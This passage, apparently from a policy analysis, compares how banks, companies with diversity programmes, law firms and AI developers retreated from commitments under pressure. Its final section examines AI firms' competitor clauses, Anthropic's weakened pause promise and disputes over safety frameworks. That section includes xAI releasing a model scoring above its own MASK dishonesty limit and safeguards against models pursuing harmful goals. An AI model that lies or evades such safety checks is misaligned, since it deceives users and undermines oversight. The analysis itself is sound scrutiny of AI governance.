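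Banks with less to fear from American politicians mostly stayed, which, according to the table of predictions, also favours a common shock. In August 2025, ING and ABN Amro in the Netherlands, Swedbank and SEB in Sweden, and Danske Bank in Denmark all publicly backed the alliance, although banks holding almost half its assets had left. Any threshold these banks had for following others out was therefore high. They were under pressure in the opposite direction, because the European Union has written net zero into law.

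Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network gives a different explanation in Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025). She says that members would soon have had to produce detailed transition plans, and that banks everywhere were "getting cold feet". This may explain why so few of them fought to save the alliance, but the plans were coming due for members everywhere, so it doesn't explain why banks left country by country, starting with the United States.

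The best evidence that banks influenced one another comes from the summer, when Barclays left and said that "with the departure of most of the global banks", the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition" (Cyprus Mail, *Barclays ditches climate alliance as key members pull out*, 2025). This could have been an excuse, since a bank would rather blame its peers than admit that it feared pressure from Texas. But executives at EU banks had earlier cited access to other banks as a reason to stay. That benefit shrinks with every exit, regardless of who is president, which makes the alliance look like an assurance game.

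By June 2025, BNP Paribas was questioning the value of membership but was reluctant to make headlines, and it discussed putting off a decision until around the end of the year, according to an anonymous source in Insurance Journal. The same article reports that large EU banks worried about being accused in the United States of an anti-oil bias. The election and the earlier exits therefore both gave these banks reasons to leave, and no one can say how much each contributed.

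An information cascade seems less likely, because no bank said it had deferred to its rivals' judgement about whether the alliance did any good. Legal risk may be an exception, since a bank unsure how seriously to take the antitrust threats could have learned something from Goldman Sachs's decision to leave.

The election alone would probably have driven out most of the six American banks. If they had stayed, Barclays might well have stayed too, and perhaps UBS. It is harder to say whether the Canadian and Japanese banks would have, since they had American business to protect as well as American peers to follow.

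On 27 August 2025 the alliance proposed to stop being a membership organisation, and on 3 October it announced that its members had agreed. The Dutch and Nordic banks could keep their own targets, but however high their thresholds for leaving, they no longer had an alliance to stay in. Nobody will therefore find out how many of the remaining members would have stayed.

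## Diversity programmes and law firms: who gave way to political pressure and who did not

By the time the banks began leaving their climate alliance, several large American companies had already cut back their diversity programmes. In the spring of 2025, some of the country's richest law firms made deals with the Trump administration to avoid punishment. In both cases others refused under similar pressure, so it is possible to compare how the two groups fared.

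### The rise and retreat of diversity programmes

Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes are company efforts to recruit, promote and retain women, ethnic minorities and other under-represented groups. They grew quickly after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. *The Miscalculation of Corporate DEI Risk* (Fairfax and Martinez, 2026) describes how large companies pledged tens of billions of dollars to racial-justice initiatives. To back their promises, McDonald's, Nike and Starbucks tied senior executives' pay to the share of women and minorities in leadership, and Citigroup agreed to an outside audit of its effect on racial equity.

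The retreat began in June 2024, when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck started campaigning online against one company at a time. Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November. On 21 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14173, directing federal agencies to act against illegal diversity programmes.

| Company | Date | Some of what it dropped | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor Supply | 27 June 2024 | Diversity jobs and goals, Pride sponsorship, carbon targets | Before the election |
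| John Deere | 16 July 2024 | Taking part in cultural awareness parades | Before the election |
| Ford | 28 August 2024 | Taking part in a gay-rights group's ranking of employers | Before the election |
| Walmart | 25 November 2024 | Further funding for its racial equity centre | Between election and order |
| McDonald's | 6 January 2025 | Targets for diversity in leadership | Between election and order |
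| Meta | 10 January 2025 | Its DEI team and a rule on diverse shortlists | Between election and order |
| Target | 24 January 2025 | Its diversity goals and racial equity programme | After the order |

Six of these seven companies gave way before the order, so the order didn't start the retreat, although the three that gave way just after the election could anticipate a similar order. The dates are also poor evidence of the companies' thresholds, because Starbuck began with brands that had many conservative customers, and his choice of targets partly determined which companies gave way first.

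The order gave government contractors a stronger reason to retreat. They now had to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law, but the order didn't specify which programmes were illegal. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that certifies this falsely can owe three times the government's losses. Fairfax and Martinez add that the Justice Department has used the act to investigate contractors, and that regulators have warned that diversity commitments might count against a company in a merger review. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that a federal judge in Maryland refused to block an order making contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities".

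It is hard to count how many companies changed their policies and how many changed only the wording. The closest available figures come from a May 2026 survey by Catalyst, a group that promotes women at work, and New York University's Meltzer Center. According to ESG Dive, the survey found that 77% of respondents had adjusted their efforts over the previous three years and that eight in ten companies remained committed to DEI. But "adjusted" could mean closing a department or renaming it. Companies that have given up on diversity may also be less willing to answer a survey from two organisations that promote it.

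### Whether the companies had meant it

One explanation is that companies had falsified their preferences in 2020 to please their staff, investors and customers, and stopped once they had a different audience to please. About three weeks after Starbuck's campaign began, Tractor Supply dropped its diversity goals, its carbon targets and its sponsorship of Pride festivals. Discrimination law gave it no reason to drop the carbon targets, so legal risk can't explain the whole decision, though a wish to placate rural customers can. But a company that sincerely supported its programme might also have given in to the threat of a boycott, so the speed of the retreat doesn't show what Tractor Supply wanted in 2020.

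Evidence from before the reversals is more useful. *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (Larcker, McClure and colleagues, 2025) examines American public companies that attracted bad publicity between 2008 and 2022, mostly over discrimination or inequality among their staff. Afterwards, these companies published much more about diversity and became more likely to announce a diversity target, but these disclosures were unrelated to whom they hired. Women and non-white people made up about 59% of new hires on average, and their share rose by less than one percentage point after a controversy. Almost all of the increase was in junior jobs or in departments outside the main business. Departures by women and non-white employees rose by nearly as much, so the make-up of the workforce barely changed.

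This resembles what Sastry and colleagues found at the banks, which gained better ratings for joining a climate alliance without detectably changing their lending. It suggests that many diversity programmes were shallow, as one would expect if companies had adopted them for show. However, Larcker and colleagues also found that a real increase in diverse hiring largely made up for the damage a controversy did to a company's shares, which fell by about 0.7% in the days around it and then lagged by about 3.5% a year. A company that cared only about its share price should therefore have hired more diverse staff and published less about diversity. Perhaps many companies tried to diversify and failed. The sample consists of companies in trouble and ends before the reversals, so it can't show whether the companies with the emptiest programmes were the first to drop them.

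Legal risk explains some of the later reversals better. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and McDonald's cited that ruling when it changed its policy. But the ruling didn't cover employers, and the run of reversals began a year after it. Executive Order 14173 was a more direct threat, especially to federal contractors. In the Catalyst survey, 51% of federal contractors had reduced their inclusion efforts, while 52% of companies without federal contracts were increasing theirs. A common shock that hit contractors harder should produce a difference of this kind. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since up to 48% of the companies without contracts could have been cutting back too.

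Other companies merely rebranded their programmes. In March 2025 JPMorgan replaced "equity" with "opportunity" in the name of its programme and said little else would change. A company that keeps a programme but hides it from a hostile government is falsifying its preference in the opposite direction from one that adopted a programme for show. Anyone who counts press releases will therefore overestimate how much companies have retreated.

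No single explanation covers every company's retreat. A change of audience fits Tractor Supply and the other companies that cut back before the election, and legal risk probably explains much of the retreat among contractors after January 2025. Shallow programmes made both kinds of retreat easier, because a company loses little by closing a programme that hardly affected whom it hired.

### What it cost to keep a diversity programme

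Some companies refused to retreat. Costco's board urged shareholders to reject a proposal that questioned the company's diversity programme, and on 23 January 2025 about 98% of votes went against the proposal. The next day, Target announced that it was retreating from its own diversity programme.

In August 2026 the political scientists Jacob Grumbach and Hanna Folsz published a report on whether companies like Costco had suffered financially for their decision. They sorted S&P 500 companies into those that had kept their diversity commitments and those that had cut them, using executives' statements, annual reports, shareholder votes and a database of corporate policies. They compared the two groups' revenue and abnormal returns. According to HR Dive, they measured each company against others of the same size and industry, so that a bad year for discount shops, for example, wouldn't look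 like the effect of a diversity policy.

Share returns for companies that kept their programmes, including Apple, Costco, Delta and JPMorgan, were "indistinguishable" from those of companies that cut them, such as Citigroup, IBM, Target and Walmart. In some of the analyses, the companies that kept their programmes did slightly better. Grumbach concluded that large companies had "folded under pressure for no financial gain".

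If so, many boards overestimated the harm that holding out would do to their companies. In a threshold model, this error would lower their thresholds and make a cascade more likely. The mistake was easy to make in January 2025, because nobody yet knew how the government would treat a company that refused. Grumbach told HR Dive that the fear in boardrooms was legitimate at the time. A board that waited a year would have had Costco's results to go by. Fairfax and Martinez argue that boards also neglected the legal and reputational risks of dropping a programme. Target's retreat set off a boycott that lasted about a year.

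But average returns can obscure a small risk of a large loss. Suppose that each company that refuses has a 2% chance of losing government business worth 30% of its value. The expected loss is 0.6%, and on average 49 companies in 50 will lose nothing. A study of fifty such companies could easily find no difference in returns, even though a cautious board might reasonably have paid to avoid the risk.

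The companies also chose which group to be in. Costco's shareholders backed its programme overwhelmingly, and a company without that support might have done worse if it had copied Costco. So although the companies that held out did not suffer on average, the results don't show what would have happened to the others if they had held out too. The companies are hard to classify, too. Grumbach noted that executives contradict one another and that some companies keep a programme under a new name. If a few of the companies classed as cutting their programmes had only renamed them, the two groups would look more alike than they really are.

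### Nine settlements and four lawsuits

The administration put more direct pressure on law firms. From late February 2025, Trump issued orders against firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reports that the orders threatened to revoke lawyers' security clearances, keep them out of government buildings and cancel their clients' federal contracts. The threat to clients was especially dangerous for the firms, because a client could escape it by hiring a different firm.

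| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Trump issues a memorandum against Covington & Burling, which neither sues nor settles |
| 6 March | Order against Perkins Coie |
| 11–12 March | Perkins Coie sues, and a judge temporarily blocks much of the order |
| 14 March | Order against Paul Weiss |
| 20 March | Paul Weiss settles for $40 million of free legal work |
| 25 and 27 March | Orders against Jenner & Block and WilmerHale |
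| 28 March | Both firms sue and win temporary relief; Skadden settles for $100 million |
| 1–2 April | Willkie Farr and Milbank settle for $100 million each |
| 9 April | Order against Susman Godfrey, which sues two days later |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman settle for $125 million each, and Cadwalader for $100 million |

Paul Weiss also agreed to replace its diversity practices with "merit-based hiring", according to the Washington Examiner's *Top lawyers leaving Paul Weiss months after firm struck deal with Trump*. *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026) describes its deal as the blueprint for the other eight firms' deals. The nine deals totalled $940 million. AP's *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025) describes the five deals of 11 April as a way for the firms to avoid punishing orders.

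The free work the firms promised was small relative to their revenue. Paul Weiss pledged $40 million over Trump's second term, or about $10 million a year, which is about 0.3% of its 2025 revenue of $3.26 billion. The firms may not owe even that, since several veteran lawyers think the deals are not legally valid, as Johnson (2025) reports in *Trump’s deals with law firms are like deals ‘made with a gun to the head’*. By September 2025 it was unclear what most of the firms had done to honour them, although Kirkland had worked on trade deals for the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law’s Trump Deals Pose Ongoing Risks, Keker Leaders Warn*.

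All four firms that sued won. Perkins Coie won on 2 May 2025, Jenner & Block on 23 May and WilmerHale on 27 May, according to a Washington Legal Foundation brief (2026), and Susman Godfrey won on 27 June. All four judges found that the orders violated the firms' First Amendment right to free speech, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. One of them, Richard Leon, was a Republican appointee. The administration had stated in the orders that it was retaliating against the firms, which made the cases easier to decide. A company would find it harder to win in court against a government that punished it without giving reasons.

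The Justice Department appealed. On 2 March 2026 it told the appeals court that it would drop the cases, but it reversed that decision within a day. The court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Three judges heard arguments on 14 May. Two of them, both Obama appointees, asked whether a president could deny security clearances to any group he disliked. The third, the Trump appointee Neomi Rao, doubted that the court had the power to review decisions about clearances. The appeal was still pending on 17 July, according to Thomas and Scarcella (2026), in *Trump administration discloses subpoenas to law firms in fight with US lawyer group*.

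### Which firms fought

Of the five firms that received an executive order, four sued and only Paul Weiss settled. Eight other firms settled before Trump had issued any order against them. Firms with an order against them had already suffered the damage and could ask a judge to block a specific document, while firms that expected an order had nothing so definite to challenge and could still avoid the damage by settling. Courage alone therefore doesn't explain why the four sued and the eight settled. This difference doesn't excuse Paul Weiss, which had an order to challenge and settled eight days after a judge had sided with Perkins Coie.

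Size doesn't neatly separate the firms that settled from those that didn't. Kirkland and Latham, which settled, each had thousands of lawyers, while Susman Godfrey, which didn't, had only about 200. But Perkins Coie and WilmerHale also didn't settle, and each had around a thousand lawyers, more than twice as many as Cadwalader, which settled.

The kind of work a firm does is a better guide to whether it settled. Susman Godfrey handles only lawsuits, and Jenner & Block and WilmerHale are best known for litigation and investigations. Most of the firms that settled earn much of their money from mergers, private equity and finance. Their clients often need a regulator's approval, so they have reason to prefer lawyers on good terms with the government. A litigator's clients may instead want someone who will stand up to it. Matthew Diller, a law professor at Fordham, said in ABA Journal's *Some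 want to leave law firms with White House agreements* that the lawsuits had helped the brands of the firms that brought them.

Firms that specialise in deals are also easier to break up. *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault* (2025) argues that years of poaching one another's deal lawyers had weakened the bonds within firms like Paul Weiss and perhaps left them more open to pressure. A partner who joined for money can leave for the same reason and take clients along, and each departure gives the remaining partners more reason to go. Bloomberg Tax's *Paul Weiss Strategy Tested as Partners Exit Post-Trump Deal* (2025) reports that Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, said the order threatened the firm's survival. He also told staff that rival firms had responded to the order by courting its clients and lawyers. If he was right, Paul Weiss settled partly because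 it feared a threshold cascade among its own partners.

This account came after everyone knew which firms had settled. Paul Weiss was famous for litigation as well as deals, and in 2018 Karp had rallied more than 30 law firm leaders to help reunite immigrant families the first Trump administration had separated. In January 2025, an observer might well have named Paul Weiss first among the firms that would resist.

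### What happened to their clients and staff

*Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point*, by the legal journalist David Lat, compares how the number of lawyers at 14 affected firms changed between 1 March and 8 September 2025. Lat reports that the nine firms that settled lost an average of 4.9% of their lawyers, and the five that didn't (Covington and the four that sued) lost 2.8%. The 100 largest American firms lost an average of 1.7%.

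A few firms account for much of this difference. A&O Shearman shrank by 10% and Cadwalader by 11%. Lat points out that A&O Shearman had recently merged and had already planned to cut partners. Assuming that Lat's figures are simple averages, the other seven firms that settled shrank by only about 3.3% on average. The figure for the firms that didn't settle also depends heavily on one firm, Perkins Coie, which shrank by 8%. Without it, the average loss in that group was 1.5%. The only two of the 14 firms to grow, Milbank and Simpson Thacher, both settled.

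Six months may also have been too short, since partners often wait for their year-end pay before they leave. Strom reports that Paul Weiss lost more than 260 lawyers in the full year after its deal, 70% more than in the year before, and hired about a quarter fewer. Damian Williams, a former federal prosecutor, left for Jenner & Block and praised its willingness to fight. Other litigators left to start their own firm but did not publicly blame the deal.

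Paul Weiss's revenue still rose by 23.8% in 2025, according to Above the Law's *Linklaters poaches two Paul Weiss litigators* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Big Companies Are Running From Law Firms That Caved to Trump* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, but this seems to have done little damage so far. Best Law Firms' *Trump’s Campaign Against Big Law Isn’t Over* calls the effect on business "more muted" than the effect on free legal work. Some partners also left the firms that sued, because of the uncertainty the orders had caused. By settling, firms seem to have lost some staff and reputation but not much revenue. The available figures don't show what the firms that sued lost by fighting.

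The firms that settled avoided executive orders but remained exposed to pressure from the administration. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 law firms, including some that had settled, in a lawsuit brought by the American Bar Association. It demanded their communications with Boris Epshteyn, a Trump adviser who had negotiated the deals. Some of the firms feared an order if they resisted, according to a New York Times report quoted in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026). Similarly, the Texas attorney general kept threatening the banks after they had left their alliance.

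### Whether the holdouts stopped further exits

The law firms that held out had a legal right that a judge could enforce within days, and for most of them, fighting the government was good advertising for the kind of work they did. Costco had no court ruling, but its shareholders had voted for its programme. Each of them refused with the approval of people whose support it needed. Tractor Supply's customers and Paul Weiss's deal partners were less likely to support a refusal. An AI company can also go to court if a government punishes it for keeping a promise, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it has no such legal protection against faster competitors.

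The lawsuits did not immediately persuade other firms to resist. All nine settlements came after Perkins Coie won temporary relief, and the last five came two weeks after Jenner & Block and WilmerHale won theirs. Senior partners at Keker, Van Nest & Peters, a litigation firm in San Francisco, publicly asked others to join them in refusing to give in, but none of the five largest firms in the table of settlements joined them.

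The settlements stopped on 11 April, three weeks before the first final ruling, so the final rulings can't have ended them. Trump had issued his last order against a firm on 9 April, and with no new orders, firms had much less reason to settle. The early court defeats may have discouraged him from issuing more, in which case the firms that sued protected the others by weakening the threat, whether or not they inspired anyone. He may also have got most of what he wanted. Strom notes that he has not targeted another firm since the judges ruled.

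Many firms gave way without signing a deal, and some that signed later opposed the administration in court. In July 2025, after all four firms that sued had won, a Reuters investigation found that dozens of large firms had cut back on free legal work, diversity programmes and cases that might bring them into conflict with Trump, according to an earlier article by Thomas and Scarcella. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that its usual partner firms had stopped taking new cases because of "messaging from the White House". By September, at least four of the firms that had settled were involved in lawsuits against the administration over issues such as tariffs and immigration, according to The Law Reporters' *Law Firms that Cut Deals With Trump Now Battling his Administration in Court* (2025).

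## How AI companies weakened their commitments to pause

Unlike the banks and law firms that gave in to pressure, which mostly feared governments, AI companies that had promised to pause had more to fear from one another. Several added competitor clauses to their safety frameworks, which let a company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose promise had been among the strictest, went further by promising to pause only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals are careful too.

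### How competitor clauses spread

METR suggested an exception for competition in the 2023 post that introduced responsible scaling policies. It warned that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. A company could therefore keep scaling if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried every other way to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky (2026) reproduces the passage in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop the proposal, and he later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy.

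| Date | Company | When it could relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | If a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | If other developers did not adopt similar safeguards |
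| April 2025 | OpenAI | If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic widened its own exception in a footnote in 2024, and the change attracted little notice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also mentions it in a footnote. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company reasoned that if a rival was already putting the world at serious risk, Anthropic's models would add little to the danger, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised that if it did so, it would admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

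OpenAI put its clause about rivals in the main text, and it got more attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had previously said it would release nothing it rated above "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it could release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said the line foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

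Google DeepMind's condition was vaguer, and Meta didn't state one explicitly. But Meta judged a model partly by whether it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model could count as acceptable if a rival had an equally dangerous one. Anthropic had designed its 2023 baseline to prevent this.

The companies' wording is similar, and OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, whose broad clause came six months earlier. Both companies could also have drawn on METR's proposal, which was public.

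A competitor clause is close to a written threshold, usually of one rival. It can start a cascade even if nobody cares about reputation. Suppose that company A is a leading developer whose clause covers any rival, while company B's clause covers only the leading developers. If a small start-up releases a dangerous model without safeguards and A relaxes its own in response, B may then relax too, without either company breaking its pledge.

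### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The company called it a comprehensive rewrite.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a model that needs stronger security** | "We will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals are careful |
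| **A released model that lacks the required safeguards** | Use interim measures; if those fail, withdraw it until the safeguards exist | Report the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it |
| **Security against theft by states** | Required for the most dangerous models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **Public reporting** | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | An overall report on risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

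Anthropic's rewritten policy lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic would like to follow the industry-wide measures too, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists hardly differ for the dangers Anthropic already knows how to handle. If a model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections, which it expects to meet the industry standard.

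Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ much more from its own plans when a model could automate AI research. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. The argument would also have to cover theft or misuse by the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the chance that the model had dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, log and analyse its AI development, test its models for bad behaviour, improve its red-teaming and publish the results. It could do all of this, conclude that a model was still dangerous, and train the next one anyway. If its report justified that decision mainly by pointing to the danger from rivals' models, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company would have to approve the report.

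The appendix on competitors describes three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
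| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. The second promise is also fragile because it applies only if every such rival is careful. If four such rivals each had an independent 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 66%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they did, and it conceded that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

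Both versions make Anthropic's conduct depend on its rivals', but Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could loosen them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the policy now favours carrying on instead of caution.

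### Revisions since February

Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which it described as a clarification. The appendix now includes a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This may reassure people who thought Anthropic had ruled out a pause, but it does not oblige the company to do anything. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

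Some other changes concern what counts as dangerous. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon if it could "significantly help" a team of experts. Since version 3.3, in May, it must be able to replace scarce, world-class specialists. The new threshold is more precise, but probably also harder to reach.

The threshold for automated research matters more, because the two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026), a model crosses it if the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

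For the second, Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. If the computing power used for training and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic specified in July that a steady overall pace would not count, even if AI was doing so much of the research that progress would otherwise have slowed sharply. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research for some time before either promise to delay applied.

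### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The argument depends on how careless the rivals are. In Gan's model of three labs, described earlier, one lab's restraint made a catastrophe less likely because the other two slowed down as well. But Gan's labs are equally careful, so it doesn't matter which one wins. If the lab that paused was much more careful than the others, giving them the lead could raise the risk of catastrophe by more than their slower pace reduced it. To make this argument, Anthropic has to believe it is more careful than its rivals, and they could say the same of themselves.

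Anthropic also said that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and longer laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have come out. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence it could use to persuade governments and other companies. It now doubted this, and complained that governments had moved slowly and that politics had turned against regulation.

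Finally, a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later thresholds. The research organisation RAND has concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Karnofsky, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, said Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without a pause, potentially of several years, or something equally drastic. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore do the company enormous damage, with little public benefit if the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant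 capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

This closely resembles what Kuran called knowledge falsification, except that the pressure came from the company's own rule and the burden of obeying it. It is a strong argument against letting a company decide whether it has to pause. One remedy is to remove the pause, and another is to let somebody outside the company judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for outside review of its risk reports, and it required such review only for highly capable models whose public reports left out important information.

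Karnofsky also disagreed that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer mutual restraint. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity, and he did not regard improving coordination as a key purpose of the policy. If he is right, even a repeated game with good monitoring wouldn't restrain those companies, and the appendix's promise to be careful if all the others are careful too would probably never take effect. He has described that promise as a signal of intentions more than a solution.

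### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and the old version had a competitor clause. Karnofsky acknowledged that people still came to think the company had bound itself to pause. He also acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, blames Anthropic more heavily in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He quotes an old exchange in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that people took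 jobs and gave support partly on this basis, so Anthropic should lose some trust even if dropping the promise was right.

He accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he disputes that the old footnote made it a small change. The footnote covered the case where a rival had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to cross such a threshold, unless its lead is clear enough to trigger the appendix. Mowshowitz thought in April 2026 that Anthropic was arguably already in the lead, the situation in which this difference would matter most.

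Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably after comparing the company's alternatives, which were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and later use the footnote. Relying on the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little danger even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred an open change with more reporting, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

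But they think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither promise would have made it lose its lead, so competition doesn't explain why it didn't make them. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation that would solve it.

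Karnofsky responded to the charge of starting a race to the bottom by arguing that a promise nobody would keep was doing little good. He expected companies that had made such a promise only for appearances to abandon it as soon as it constrained them, and he thought a last-minute reversal would send a worse signal than a reasoned revision.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted such an outcome in July 2024, writing that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", a line quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that frontier AI requires so much money and computing power that even a company founded for safety must satisfy investors and suppliers, who won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Version 3.0 came 19 months later and bore out their prediction about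 the promise to pause. It is harder to tell whether they were right about the reason, since Anthropic has published its arguments but not what its investors wanted.

### Three disputes over compliance

Other companies faced accusations over their frameworks without having announced a change. Gallagher describes three cases investigated by the Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed the White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's website. The accounts below therefore come from the Midas Project, which made the accusations, but they include each company's answer.

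xAI's framework of August 2025 set a numerical limit on dishonesty. The company would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe to be true. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The Midas Project objected that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on a computer by itself. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That could mean that the limit was working, or that xAI had aimed for the number.

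OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "high" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the first of its models to get that rating. According to the Midas Project, the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself pursuing harmful goals. OpenAI said its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded the wording was not ambiguous.

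On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this was never confirmed.

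xAI's case is the clearest, because it set a number and exceeded it. In the other two, outsiders would have needed OpenAI's drafting notes or Google's internal test results to settle the matter. None of the three companies used competition as its defence. OpenAI had a competitor clause available, but relying on it would have meant accusing a rival and admitting that its own safeguards fell short. Arguing about the scope of a rule was easier.

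The disputes also matter for determining which company went first. xAI released its coding model six months before Anthropic's version 3.0, and Google updated Deep Think 12 days before it, so neither company could have been reacting to Anthropic's change.

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2026, its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

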